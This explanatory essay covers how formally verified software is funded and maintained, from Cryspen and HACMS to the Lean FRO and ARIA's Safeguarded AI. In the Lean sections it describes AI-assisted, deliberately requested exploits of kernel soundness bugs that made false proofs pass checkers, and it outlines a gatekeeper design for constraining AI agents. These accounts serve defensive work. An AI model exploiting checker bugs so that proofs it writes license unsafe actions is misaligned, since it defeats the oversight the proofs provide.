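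Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) presented three bugs. The simplest concerns rounding in ML-KEM. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, a program can add N/2 before dividing and then drop the remainder. One function divides by 3,329 and correctly adds 1,664. Its counterpart divides by 2^d, where d is the number of bits in a compressed value, and should add half of 2^d. The specification also added 1,664 in this function, so with d = 1 it turned 0 into 832 instead of 0.

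Symbolic Software overstates this slightly by claiming that the specification was wrong for every input at all five values of d it lists. At d = 11, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, though the specification was still plainly wrong. A second error left a necessary conversion out of the encryption specification. The third was a false lemma that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit into a single bit.

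In all three cases the Rust code that users run was correct, so Bhargavan's statement about the verified code is still true if it refers only to that code. But a completed proof would have exposed the mismatch between code and specification. The critics asked why nobody had noticed it, and found that the build system accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs. It skipped some of them by default because they were on a list of slow modules, and nothing in the repository turned on the full check. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified.

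This is the most damaging finding, and it conflicts with Bhargavan's statement that all the code must pass verification before any change can merge. Cryspen may have run fuller checks elsewhere, but a full check would have rejected the false lemma. Mathlib and the AFP reject any contribution containing a `sorry`, and a similar rule for everything labelled "verified" would have exposed the problem immediately.

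Both sides had a commercial interest. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and its posts end with an invitation to hire it. It accuses Cryspen of blocking its account and of closing its proposed fixes, then adopting them days later. Cryspen's security policy allows it to close reports that don't follow its procedure, and Bhargavan asked reviewers to work with the company constructively. The technical findings don't depend on either side's conduct, because they can be checked in public code.

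Cryspen began to revise its documentation in the week of the reply, and its *Security Policy* promises a public advisory for every release with bug fixes from February 2026. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that firmly takes Kobeissi's side. The criticism continued, and by April Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had counted 16 vulnerabilities in six projects and also criticized gaps in hax itself.

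A company that sells verified code has a reason to overstate what its proofs show, and few customers can read F* well enough to notice. Because the source code was public, an outsider could find out what the build system actually checked. Buyers of closed products would need an independent examiner, such as the aviation authorities that rule on the evidence for CompCert. Even a simple public record of which proofs ran on which version, like the one the seL4 Foundation keeps, would make exaggeration harder.

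### Code that Amazon verifies for its own use

Amazon has less need to convince others of the value of its proofs, because it runs much of its verified code itself. Cedar is its open-source language for rules about who may do what in an application. Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved, for example, that a request is denied unless some rule permits it, and that a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule that permits it. The product is a separate program in Rust, which the team checks against the Lean model by running both on large numbers of random inputs, much as Yang and colleagues compared compilers. Testing can miss differences that a proof about the Rust code would rule out, but this approach lets the engineers write fast, ordinary Rust.

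SampCert generates the random noise required for differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics while limiting what they reveal about any one person. The privacy guarantee fails if the noise has the wrong distribution. Amazon uses SampCert in a service that lets companies analyse combined data. SampCert's proofs rely on Mathlib's probability theory, which volunteers had written for their own reasons.

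If either program is wrong, Amazon's own customers are exposed, so Amazon has a direct reason to pay for proofs and keep them working. Rivals may use the open-source code, but that costs Amazon little because it earns its money from the services built on the code. Amazon also employs Lean's chief architect. But it will maintain Cedar and SampCert only as long as its services need them, and it has no particular reason to add features that only outsiders want. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both, although the two projects differed considerably in how they documented their proofs and whether they ran them automatically. Evidently, verified code still has a boundary between proved and unproved parts even when its developer uses it.

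### What customers pay for

Companies have supplied certification evidence and long-term support, which research groups can rarely provide. An aircraft manufacturer can contact AbsInt about a compiler fault years after the original researchers have moved on to other subjects.

Customers are much less willing to pay for something everyone can use. Cryspen's *EIC Transition Project* lists Amazon and Apple among the large companies that now invest heavily in verifying their most critical systems, but calls verification too slow and costly for general use. The tools that might make it cheaper have depended largely on public grants. INRIA paid for the research behind CompCert before there was a product to license, and Everest did the same for HACL*.

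Specifications fare worst. Bhargavan added the faulty ML-KEM specification in August 2024, and nobody reported the errors for 18 months. A careful review by a few experts would probably have taken very little work compared with the proofs. Every company that verifies an implementation of ML-KEM needs a correct formal version of the same standard, but customers who pay for working code get it even when the specification is wrong, as libcrux's users did.

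## HACMS and DeepSpec: fixed-term programmes paid for by the US government

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) and DeepSpec were fixed-term research programmes. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran HACMS from 2012 to 2017 to make drones, helicopters and other vehicles hard to hack. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at American universities, began funding DeepSpec in 2016 to connect verified components that different teams had built.

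### How DARPA ran HACMS

DARPA hires programme managers for a few years at a time. Each proposes a technical goal, chooses teams at companies and universities to work on parts of it, and can change direction along the way. In an interview with Statecraft, Joshua Elliott, a programme manager from 2017 to 2023, discusses the unusual freedom of the job. The drawback of such short terms is that the person who starts a programme may leave before it ends. ARIA, the British agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, has copied much of this model.

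HACMS had three programme managers in about five years: Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards. Fisher, a computer scientist from Tufts University, presented the programme to potential bidders in February 2012, according to DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012). The three managers also wrote the fullest account of the results, *The HACMS program* (2017). They had an interest in presenting the programme as a success, but they describe the tests in enough detail for readers to judge them.

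Fisher and colleagues write that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS, because the two systems showed that the idea had some chance of working. Public research institutes in Australia and France had already taken on the riskiest part of the work by developing them.

The teams worked on pairs of vehicles. Every researcher in the programme could develop and test tools on one vehicle in each pair. The other was proprietary or restricted, and only people connected with its maker could apply the tools to it. The aircraft team had a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. NICTA, the Australian centre that developed seL4, supplied operating systems, and Galois, a US software company, created languages for writing safer code. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built tools for checking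 the overall design. More than 100 people took part in HACMS, according to AFCEA's *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot*.

HACMS had three 18-month phases. At the end of each, the teams had to hand working vehicles to a red team of professional hackers, who tried to break in. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team had the source code and all the documentation, and that its members even took part in design meetings. They were not allowed to touch the vehicles or attack the hardware, because DARPA was mainly worried about remote attacks that could hit many vehicles at once.

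### What the attackers could and could not do

The red team first spent six weeks on the unmodified vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. In one demonstration, the hackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

The aircraft team then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's case study *HACMS*. It wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language from Galois that rules out certain memory errors and compiles to C. Programmers use Tower, another Galois language, to describe the tasks that run on the quadcopter and how they are connected. Tower then generates the connecting code and a model of the whole design.

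A tool called AGREE checks such a model one component at a time. Suppose the flight controller works correctly only if every command it receives comes from the real operator. The flight controller's engineers record this as an assumption, and the radio software's engineers record a matching guarantee. AGREE checks that the guarantee covers the assumption, so nobody has to analyse both programs together.

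By the end of the first phase, the team had proved that the quadcopter:

- is memory safe, which rules out a large class of common attacks;
- drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials;
- eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

The last property does not help if an attacker jams the radio. All three are also much weaker than the functional correctness proof for seL4, and they don't show that the quadcopter flies well. It had only about 80% of its satellite navigation features back by then. But the three properties were enough for this test, in which the red team had found no way in after six weeks.

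The second phase tested a more realistic design, because manufacturers can rarely replace all the software in a vehicle. The team added a second computer, which ran seL4 with two partitions. One held the verified code that communicated with the ground, and the other held ordinary Linux with unverified camera software. Boeing set up Little Bird in a similar way.

This time the red team also got root access to Linux, which gave it full administrator rights there. It attacked from within Linux while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera software, but it could not get out of the Linux partition or disturb the flight. It also failed against the Little Bird helicopter, whose safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

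In the third phase, both aircraft gained a geofence, a program that overrides the other software to keep the vehicle inside a permitted area. On Little Bird, the team proved the geofence functionally correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera could make the helicopter leave the permitted area.

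DARPA says the red team attacked Little Bird from its camera partition while two test pilots were flying it, but Fisher and colleagues report an in-flight attack only on the quadcopter. Either way, the attackers failed. Hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed in 2021, when DARPA invited them to steal a drone that ran seL4.

It is harder to say how much of this success came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, and the team added authentication, changed the hardware and replaced most of the code at the same time. An unverified redesign might also have kept remote attackers out for six weeks. The root-access test is better evidence, because the attackers were already inside and seL4 had to contain them. *Towards Resilient Systems in an Increasingly Hostile World* (Fisher, 2025) also describes a similar design with an unverified kernel, where attackers overwrote the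 keys and took control from their own ground station. This is close to the right comparison, although the unverified kernel may have been an easy target.

### What HACMS cost and what outlasted it

HACMS cost about $106 million over fiscal years 2012 to 2017, based on figures in three of DARPA's budget books, *RDT&E Project Justification* (2013), *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) and *RDT&E Project Justification* (2017). The total is approximate because some of the figures are plans. For example, DARPA requested $34.5 million for 2016, but the 2017 book lists $20.5 million for that year.

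The total is about 24 times the $4.4 million estimated earlier for seL4 and its first proof. Much of the difference presumably went to vehicles, flight tests, the red team and new tools. Few other funders of verification could have paid for an experiment like this.

The budget for fiscal 2018 included no money for HACMS but requested $17 million for a new programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), which built on HACMS technology. According to Fisher and colleagues, HACMS researchers had spent part of the programme's last phase studying how other military systems, including satellites and self-driving transport vehicles, could use the tools.

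seL4 probably gained the most. It flew on Little Bird in July 2015 and was in defence products by about 2018, according to Heiser. It also had a team of its own before HACMS began and kept one afterwards. But HACMS did not finish all the verification work that its designs called for. In the last phase, the quadcopter used a version of seL4 with real-time extensions. This was probably a forerunner of the MCS configuration, which Proofcraft first proved correct in 2026.

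The prospects for the other tools were less certain. When the programme began, Infosecurity Magazine's *DARPA seeks to beef up embedded computer system security* reported that it would produce a public "high-assurance software workbench" for commercial and military developers. The teams published their tools, and anyone can download the quadcopter's code under an open-source licence. But the licence provides no money for fixing the code when a compiler or processor changes. Neither DARPA's case study nor Fisher's 2025 talk names anyone responsible for maintaining Ivory, Tower or the autopilot.

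Much of the continuity has come from people. Launchbury is chief scientist at Galois, which he founded, and Fisher returned to DARPA to direct the office that had run HACMS. Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, leads a project in a later DARPA programme. This preserves expertise as long as DARPA keeps starting related programmes, but each programme pays for new research and may have little use for an old tool.

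Fisher and colleagues had hoped for longer-lasting funding. They argued that if military buyers required proofs, contractors would have to develop the skills and tools, and could then use them for civilian products such as insulin pumps. Fisher cites a clause in the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act, but it only told the Pentagon to study methods and tools like those from HACMS. This gave contractors much less reason to invest than a requirement to supply proofs would have.

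### DeepSpec's two-sided specifications

DeepSpec, led by Andrew Appel of Princeton, had less than a tenth of HACMS's money. NSF gave it $10 million over five years, according to Penn Today, for researchers at Princeton, the University of Pennsylvania, Yale and MIT. Divided equally, that is $500,000 a year for each university, or enough for two and a half people at the earlier guess of $200,000 per person-year. It would have paid for more people if most were doctoral students.

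DeepSpec aimed to write specifications that could connect the parts of a large verified system. Slides from DeepSpec (2016) list four requirements for a "deep specification". It has to be formal, rich enough to describe complex behaviour, "live" (a computer checks its connection to the actual program), and two-sided (one proof shows that a program meets it, and another relies on it to prove something further).

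The sorting example shows why this is useful. If the specification leaves out the permutation clause, a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. Somebody who then writes a program that sorts a list and searches the result can't prove that it finds every number in the original list, because the specification doesn't require the sorted list to contain those numbers. Two-sided use might also have exposed the faulty ML-KEM specification in libcrux, since anyone who tried to prove from it that decryption recovers the original message would probably have had difficulty.

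By 2015 the researchers had already used the C language in this way. CompCert's proof shows that compiled programs behave as the formal definition of C requires. Verifiable C, a tool from Appel's group, relies on the same kind of definition to prove things about C source programs. CertiKOS, a small verified operating system from Zhong Shao's group at Yale, also relies on one. Fisher and colleagues report that its proof took 18,500 lines and one person-year for 2,000 lines of code, far less than seL4's, but they class CertiKOS as a research prototype.

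The grant was meant to extend these connections. The National Science Foundation described a plan to join compilers, operating systems, program analysis tools and processors at their specifications. Yale Daily News' *Yale joins major computing initiative* (2016) reports that Yale brought expertise in operating systems, MIT in hardware, and Penn and Princeton in compilers. In 2021 the MIT group published a proof for a network-controlled light switch that covered the application, the compiler and the processor design. The system was very small, but the proof did not have to assume that the compiler or the processor's logic was correct.

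DeepSpec's home page now describes the project in the past tense, and its parts have continued separately. INRIA and AbsInt maintain CompCert, as they did before the grant. Shao co-founded CertiK, a company that checks blockchain software. The project also set out to produce a university curriculum, and its members contributed to *Software Foundations*, the free textbook series that includes *Sort*. This teaching material may turn out to be its most useful contribution to the field, because experts were scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide.

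The connections between components are harder to maintain than the components. If the definition of C changes, somebody has to repair the proofs on both sides of it, perhaps at different universities. The owner of one component has little reason to do this work.

NSF has dealt with the short horizon by offering larger and longer grants. MIT CSAIL's *Team joins $10 million NSF grant to combat software bugs* quotes Jim Kurose, then NSF's head of computer science, as saying that the scheme supports "large project teams over a longer period of time". The scheme's current call for proposals, *Expeditions in Computing (Expeditions)*, also stresses duration. Five years is long enough to build something that several universities depend on, but a five-year grant doesn't settle who maintains it afterwards.

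### PROVERS and expMath

DARPA's current programme on verified software, PROVERS, addresses upkeep more directly. It aims to help ordinary software engineers design systems that are easy to verify, and to reduce the work of repairing proofs (DARPA, 2023). HACMS had relied on specialists for both. BAE Systems' research arm, FAST Labs, received $6 million for its part in PROVERS, according to the company's press release *DARPA Awards FAST Labs $6m PROVERS Contract* (2024).

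As in HACMS, DARPA pairs researchers who build tools with contractors who have a real system to try them on. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) presents the Collins Aerospace project, whose objectives include adoption by defence companies. Carnegie Mellon University's *Enabling Developers to Write Provably Correct Software* describes another team that wants people without specialist training to be able to prove their code correct.

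This arrangement is not ideal for shared infrastructure. According to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023), the system used in the second phase may be classified, in which case the tool builders need security clearances. A team could publish the tool but might not be able to publish the model or specification it wrote for a classified system.

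Proofcraft's PROVERS-funded seL4 proofs are among the clearest public results so far. But experts did this work, so it doesn't show that ordinary engineers can maintain proofs, and a six-week red-team exercise can't show that either. A good test would have a contractor's own staff change verified code for several years and record how much outside help they needed.

DARPA's expMath programme focuses on mathematics rather than software. It aims to build an AI "collaborator" that speeds up mathematical research, partly by helping to break problems into smaller results. It runs for three years from January 2026, with an evaluation every six months, according to HigherGov (2025), a site that tracks government contracts. The overall budget is not public, but HigherGov's *HR001126CE054* lists a contract worth up to $5.05 million for the University of California, Los Angeles.

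DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* refers to a wide gap between AI and research in pure mathematics, but Anthropic's system has since formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. DARPA may still learn something that AI companies don't measure, because it requires its teams to run studies with human participants to show that the AI makes mathematicians faster (DARPA, 2025). But it also limits the programme to pure mathematics, so the programme is unlikely to pay for formal models of machines or physical processes, which provable safety needs more.

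### Who takes over when the money stops

DARPA addresses the maintenance problem through what it calls transition, in which the armed services and their contractors adopt the tools and pay for them from then on. DARPA told Supply Chain Connect that many of its formal methods tools had already moved to the services "for further development and operational deployment" (*DARPA Rolls Out New Software Systems Accelerator Program*).

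Even so, DARPA now spends extra money on this step. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes a programme that helps the military services try the tools on real weapon systems and will produce a guide for others. Its first project is the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone. According to DARPA, testing a typical software upgrade for an older weapon system can take 12 to 18 months, so the Air Force could save a lot of time if proofs replaced some of the tests. MeriTalk reports that each Capstone project runs for about two years and measures cost and the expertise required. A smaller scheme, the Accelerator, offers seed money for 18-month projects in which tool developers work with defence companies.

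These projects could fix a weakness in HACMS, which gave contractors an impressive demonstration but little evidence about what the methods would cost them. But they came late, and Fisher's transition plan from February 2025, almost eight years after the final HACMS demonstrations, still included developing "various sustainment models and mechanisms".

Transition also works better for products than for shared infrastructure. Like Amazon with Cedar, the Reaper's manufacturer would have good reason to maintain the verified components it uses, but much less reason to keep a general library working with new versions of a proof assistant. Fisher and colleagues list accurate models of processors and operating system interfaces among the main unsolved problems, and say these take a lot of work but could benefit many applications. A programme like HACMS could pay for such models and test them rigorously,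 but somebody else would have to maintain them after the programme ended.

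## The Lean FRO: a non-profit start-up with a five-year term

A focused research organization (FRO) hires its own staff for a single project, unlike HACMS and DeepSpec, which paid teams at existing companies and universities. The Lean FRO has developed the Lean proof assistant since July 2023, and its first five years end in mid-2028.

### How focused research organizations work

Adam Marblestone and colleagues proposed the FRO model in 2020. A year later Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research to put it into practice. Their article in Issues in Science and Technology describes the projects they look for: tools or datasets that many researchers need, and that 10 to 30 full-time employees could build in three to seven years for $20–50 million.

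Convergent Research tells applicants to use a university laboratory or a start-up if either could do the job. A new organization takes a lot of effort to set up, and there is far more venture capital than philanthropic money for science. An FRO makes sense when a project needs many engineers at industry wages, or a lot of work that nobody could publish. Lean needed both the engineers and work that rarely leads to a paper, such as faster builds and clearer error messages.

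Convergent helps founders write a detailed proposal and looks for donors, but does not fund FROs itself. A gift of $10 million or more can launch an FRO, and other donors can join with $1 million or more, sometimes on condition that the project makes adequate progress. Convergent says it has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 donors. It tries to raise as much money as possible at the start, because FROs find it hard to raise more midway.

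Many early FRO proposals had fixed numerical milestones like DARPA's, but Convergent's founders found it hard to foresee the right ones years ahead. They now keep the long-term aim fixed, revise near-term goals several times a year and set points at which a team may have to abandon the project. Convergent also sits on FROs' boards, and each FRO recruits a committee of experts to help find users and a long-term home for its work. With ARIA, the British research agency, Convergent ran an open call for new FROs in fields that included mathematics for safe AI. Nearly 100 teams applied, and five got a six-month residency to develop their plans.

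Convergent expects people to accept jobs that last about five years because they may then be the leading experts in a new field. This arrangement suits a project like EvE Bio, which is mapping how approved drugs interact with human receptors and can publish the map when it is done. It suits a proof assistant less well, because Lean will still need its experts after 2028, when they will have many other job offers.

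### From Microsoft Research to a non-profit

Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013 at Microsoft Research. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, credits de Moura with persuading Microsoft to make Lean open source, which later let others continue the work outside the company. In July 2023 de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO as a non-profit under Convergent. De Moura is the FRO's chief architect but works for Amazon Web Services (AWS). Ullrich is head of engineering.

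The Lean FRO hired eleven people in its first year and set up a board of directors and an advisory board. Its review of that year thanks four donors: Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Richard Merkin and Founders Pledge. Alex Gerko gave $5 million in 2025. De Moura (2026) explains in *The State of Lean* that Gerko's gift supports a three-year project on Lean's user interface by one principal and four senior engineers. If the whole gift goes to these five people, it comes to $333,000 per person-year, so the earlier guess of $200,000 may be too low for senior engineers.

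The FRO does not seem to publish its budget. Eleven people for five years and five more for three would make 70 person-years, which would cost between $14 million and $23 million at those two rates. That is around the bottom of Convergent's usual range.

In its first roadmap, the Lean FRO planned to spend five years steering Lean "towards self-sustainability" and to move it to a foundation like those behind Linux and the programming language Rust. A year later, it reported that donors had given enough to put Lean on a strong path to self-sufficiency. This is an odd description because the donations may not be renewed.

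### Results against the yearly plans

The FRO chose five measures of success. In the first year, monthly active users rose by 49%, packages by 372% and courses that use Lean by 89%. Some of the growth in packages may come from a change in counting, because the FRO planned to switch from GitHub labels to its own new package registry. The figures also do not show how much of the growth the FRO caused, because AI companies were taking up Lean at the same time and might have done so anyway.

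The fourth measure was the time Lean takes to check a million lines, which the FRO found harder to improve and to interpret. The fifth, the "overhead factor", divides the length of a proof in Lean by its length in ordinary prose. If a ten-line argument takes 200 lines of Lean, the factor is 20, and the FRO had noted that it was often higher. This was the most direct measure of how much work Lean saves or creates, but after a year the FRO concluded that it could not calculate the factor reliably. The factor would be even less meaningful now that AI systems write millions of lines.

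None of the five indicates how often a new version of Lean breaks users' proofs. This seems worth measuring, because most projects in Ilin's archive failed to compile after some upgrades. The FRO now plans more tests of how its changes affect outside projects.

Its engineering record is easier to judge. For its second year, the Lean FRO promised a reference manual, a new website, parallel processing and a powerful new proof command, `grind`, and it had delivered all of them by January 2026. The memory needed to open all of Mathlib fell from 6 gigabytes to 3. De Moura's figures for six releases imply that the number of processor instructions needed to build Mathlib fell by about a fifth. More than a third of that reduction came from one change by an outside contributor, Jovan Gerbscheid. The FRO had also promised a better process for Mathlib's pull requests, but the backlog nearly doubled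 between September 2024 and September 2025.

Several goals for the third year slipped, as a comparison of the Lean FRO's plan for that year with its Lean FRO roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 shows:

| Promised by July 2026 | New plan |
| --- | --- |
| Release candidate for version 1.0 of the standard library | Bring basic modules close to stabilization |
| Code formatter for the editor | Ship it in this period |
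| New notation for writing and verifying programs | Complete it in this period |
| Compiler support for faster memory use (stack allocation) | Design it now and start building in early 2027 |

The new roadmap covers six months instead of a year, because the FRO thinks its field is changing too quickly to plan further ahead. The FRO has already changed its priorities because of AI. It decided not to build a debugger, since AI agents are good at finding bugs, and it is turning its interface for those agents into a full product. It also runs three AI projects: Tau Ceti, Hex and Palomar.

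Shorter plans fit Convergent's experience with milestones, but they are less helpful to people who have to keep old proofs working. De Moura promised in January that 2026 would be the last year of significant changes to the language and standard library. If even the basic modules will only be close to stable in February 2027, that deadline will probably slip too.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

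The kernel bug mentioned earlier, number 14576 on Lean's public list of issues, became known on 25 July 2026 through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Ramana Kumar used AI to produce an invalid Lean proof that this is false. The kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

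The bug involved types that refer to themselves inside another type. For example, a programmer can define a tree as a node that holds a list of smaller trees:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

To check this, the kernel generates its own copy of `List` for trees only and then checks the two definitions together. Now take a container with a second parameter, B, that its contents never use:

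```
inductive Labelled (A B : Type) where
  | mk : A → Labelled A B
```

A value of type `Labelled Tree X` contains a tree but nothing of type X. If a definition of trees used this container, X disappeared from the kernel's copy, so the kernel never checked whether X was valid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that an invalid X could lead to a proof of `False`, from which every statement follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

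In normal use, the part of Lean that prepares code for the kernel would have rejected the invalid expression. Kumar's proof avoided this step with a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and can send definitions straight to the kernel. People who wrote ordinary proofs were therefore very unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. Nanoda did check X, but it had a different bug in checking expressions that extract one field from a structure. In the false proof, the part that the kernel did not check contained an expression that old versions of nanoda accepted.

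On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The FRO had a fix within an hour. Its engineer Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

Openwall (2026), a security site, compared the danger to an attack on a software supply chain. A malicious package could make false results look proved, and projects that relied on it would inherit them. Comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs in isolation, did not stop this exploit, according to the Lean Language Reference. The Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes an earlier bug, found by Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol, that Comparator would have stopped. Provable safety would depend on this kind of protection, because an AI system might write the proof that lets it act. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reported having seen no AI agent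 try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then found more bugs in the kernel using the company's AI models, and nanoda caught all the errors from the first round. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), which the Lean FRO released on 21 August, fixed several others. In one, the kernel stored which expressions it had found equal and combined these results, so whether it accepted a step could depend on what it had checked before. An OpenAI agent used this bug to write two false proofs. Nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on another of the bugs.

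### Independent and verified checkers

In January 2026 de Moura had argued that if several kernels accept a proof, a bug is very unlikely to affect them all. This holds for accidental errors if different people write the kernels independently. The argument is weaker against an attacker, who can look for a bug in each kernel and build one proof that exploits them all. The kernels were also less independent than they seemed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer, Mario Carneiro, had ported that part of the code.

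Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, went further in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing full proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car that breaks down too, and thought that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. Nanoda's rejection of OpenAI's false proofs weakens his case against independent checkers, although those proofs came from a deliberate search for bugs, not normal use. A second checker also makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs two bugs instead of one. His criticism of Lean's kernel has held up better, since the official kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++ and de Moura is now trying to simplify it.

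Breitner tried to solve the problem with a checker that comes with its own proof. He started on 30 July, during a leave before the birth of his first child. He abandoned his first design because it was too slow. One by-product was a tool that builds all of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones, which is similar to what Paulson wanted.

The eventual result was con-leche, a kernel written in Lean. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Anthropic's Claude, closely supervised by Breitner, wrote con-leche and proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so its algorithm can never accept a proof of `False` as long as that set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

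The official kernel checks the proof about con-leche, and con-leche also relies on Lean's unverified compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well. Con-leche and con-ron are among the five kernels that come with Lean, and since version 4.35 one command runs all five. In November, people used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

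The FRO deserves credit for the quick fix, and for employing someone who knew Lean well enough to produce con-leche. But Breitner says that being on leave, without a particular assignment, encouraged him to try more experimental ideas. Few roadmaps would have allowed for that, or for the outside help the work drew on, including checkers by independent developers and OpenAI's search for bugs.

Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, discussed Lean's reliability in October and distinguished its logic from its software. On the logic, he cited a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses. The paper also translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra assumptions about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore mean a contradiction in a theory that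 most mathematicians trust. This fits de Moura's description of the Collatz bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Werner's result doesn't establish whether a particular kernel implements the logic correctly, so con-leche's proof fills an important gap.

Checkers also now have to handle much larger proofs. Hales's Kepler proof took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines, while Anthropic's system produced its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to de Moura, another project exceeds 50 million lines, and the current way of running external kernels does not scale to that size. Many people also fail to run the checks that already exist. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, but a month later nobody had systematically run the tests that Xena recommends for AI-written proofs. The FRO wants to make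 independent checking a routine step for every user.

### Who will run Lean after 2028

The FRO repeated its plan for a foundation in its second roadmap but left it out of the third and fourth. Its website still mentions long-term self-sustainability, and no plan for 2028 seems to be public. The FRO could ask for more time, since Convergent's usual limit of seven years would take it to 2030.

Funding looks like a less urgent problem than it did a year ago. In July 2026 Amazon promised "substantial, long-term financial support", according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. The donation was the largest the FRO had ever received, so it presumably exceeded Gerko's $5 million. ITPro's *Amazon targets agent safety gains with investment in team behind Lean* reports that Amazon hopes the support will help make AI agents safer. The Lean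 FRO says Gerko's firm, XTX Markets, has since announced further support.

This still leaves the FRO dependent on a few large donors. AI start-ups that build on Lean have given much less, as far as is known. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* calls Lean the backbone of the company's mission, but the gift would pay for only about one senior engineer for a year. Another start-up, Pramaana Labs, raised $27 million in 2026 for Lean-based verification, possibly more than the FRO's staff will cost over five years.

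A foundation funded by membership fees would need many more paying members than seL4 has. Sixteen employees would cost $3.2–5.3 million a year at the two rates used above, or about 7 to 12 times the seL4 Foundation's 2026 budget. At seL4's top fee of roughly $123,000, covering that would take 26 to 43 premium members. Lean has more wealthy users than seL4, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, so this is not impossible. But they can already use Lean for free, so a foundation would have to offer them something more.

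The FRO's founders also have other employers. Amazon employs de Moura, and in late October 2026 Ullrich (2026) announced a second job, alongside his position at the FRO, as "Chief Lean Officer" at &Truth, a program verification start-up. These jobs could help Lean outlast the FRO, because both companies need a working proof assistant and employ someone who can maintain it. AbsInt has kept CompCert going for similar reasons.

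They could also make a neutral foundation harder to set up. If its technical leaders work for Amazon or &Truth, competitors of those companies may hesitate to fund it. The seL4 Foundation reduces this problem by keeping technical decisions away from paying members, and a Lean foundation would need a similar rule, especially for changes to the kernel. Without a foundation, Amazon would probably still maintain the parts of Lean that its own products use, but not necessarily the documentation, the teaching tools or the help with Mathlib's upgrades.

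## Safeguarded AI: a British government programme aimed at AI safety

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body modelled on DARPA, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA planned the programme around provable safety from the start, whereas Lean and seL4 became relevant to AI safety long after their development began. It intended to fund world models and safety specifications as well as tools. Since then, ARIA has cancelled its largest planned award and shifted its focus from power grids and supply chains to cybersecurity. It also no longer has a plan for who will maintain the software after the programme ends in late 2027.

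### The gatekeeper

The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). A developer can put thousands of questions to an AI model and count the unsafe answers, but users will think of other questions. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of this form:

*For every plausible starting condition, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p.*

There may be infinitely many such conditions, so covering them all requires a proof about a world model. A "gatekeeper", itself an AI system, would ensure that an AI agent acted only within limits backed by such a proof.

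Suppose a company wants an AI system to balance supply and demand on a power grid. Under Dalrymple's plan, the work would go roughly like this:

1. AI models help engineers write a world model of the grid and a specification, for example that the chance of a blackout in any hour stays below one in a million. Human experts audit both, because every later proof relies on them.
2. The developers train a neural network to run the grid, using methods that make the network easier to verify.
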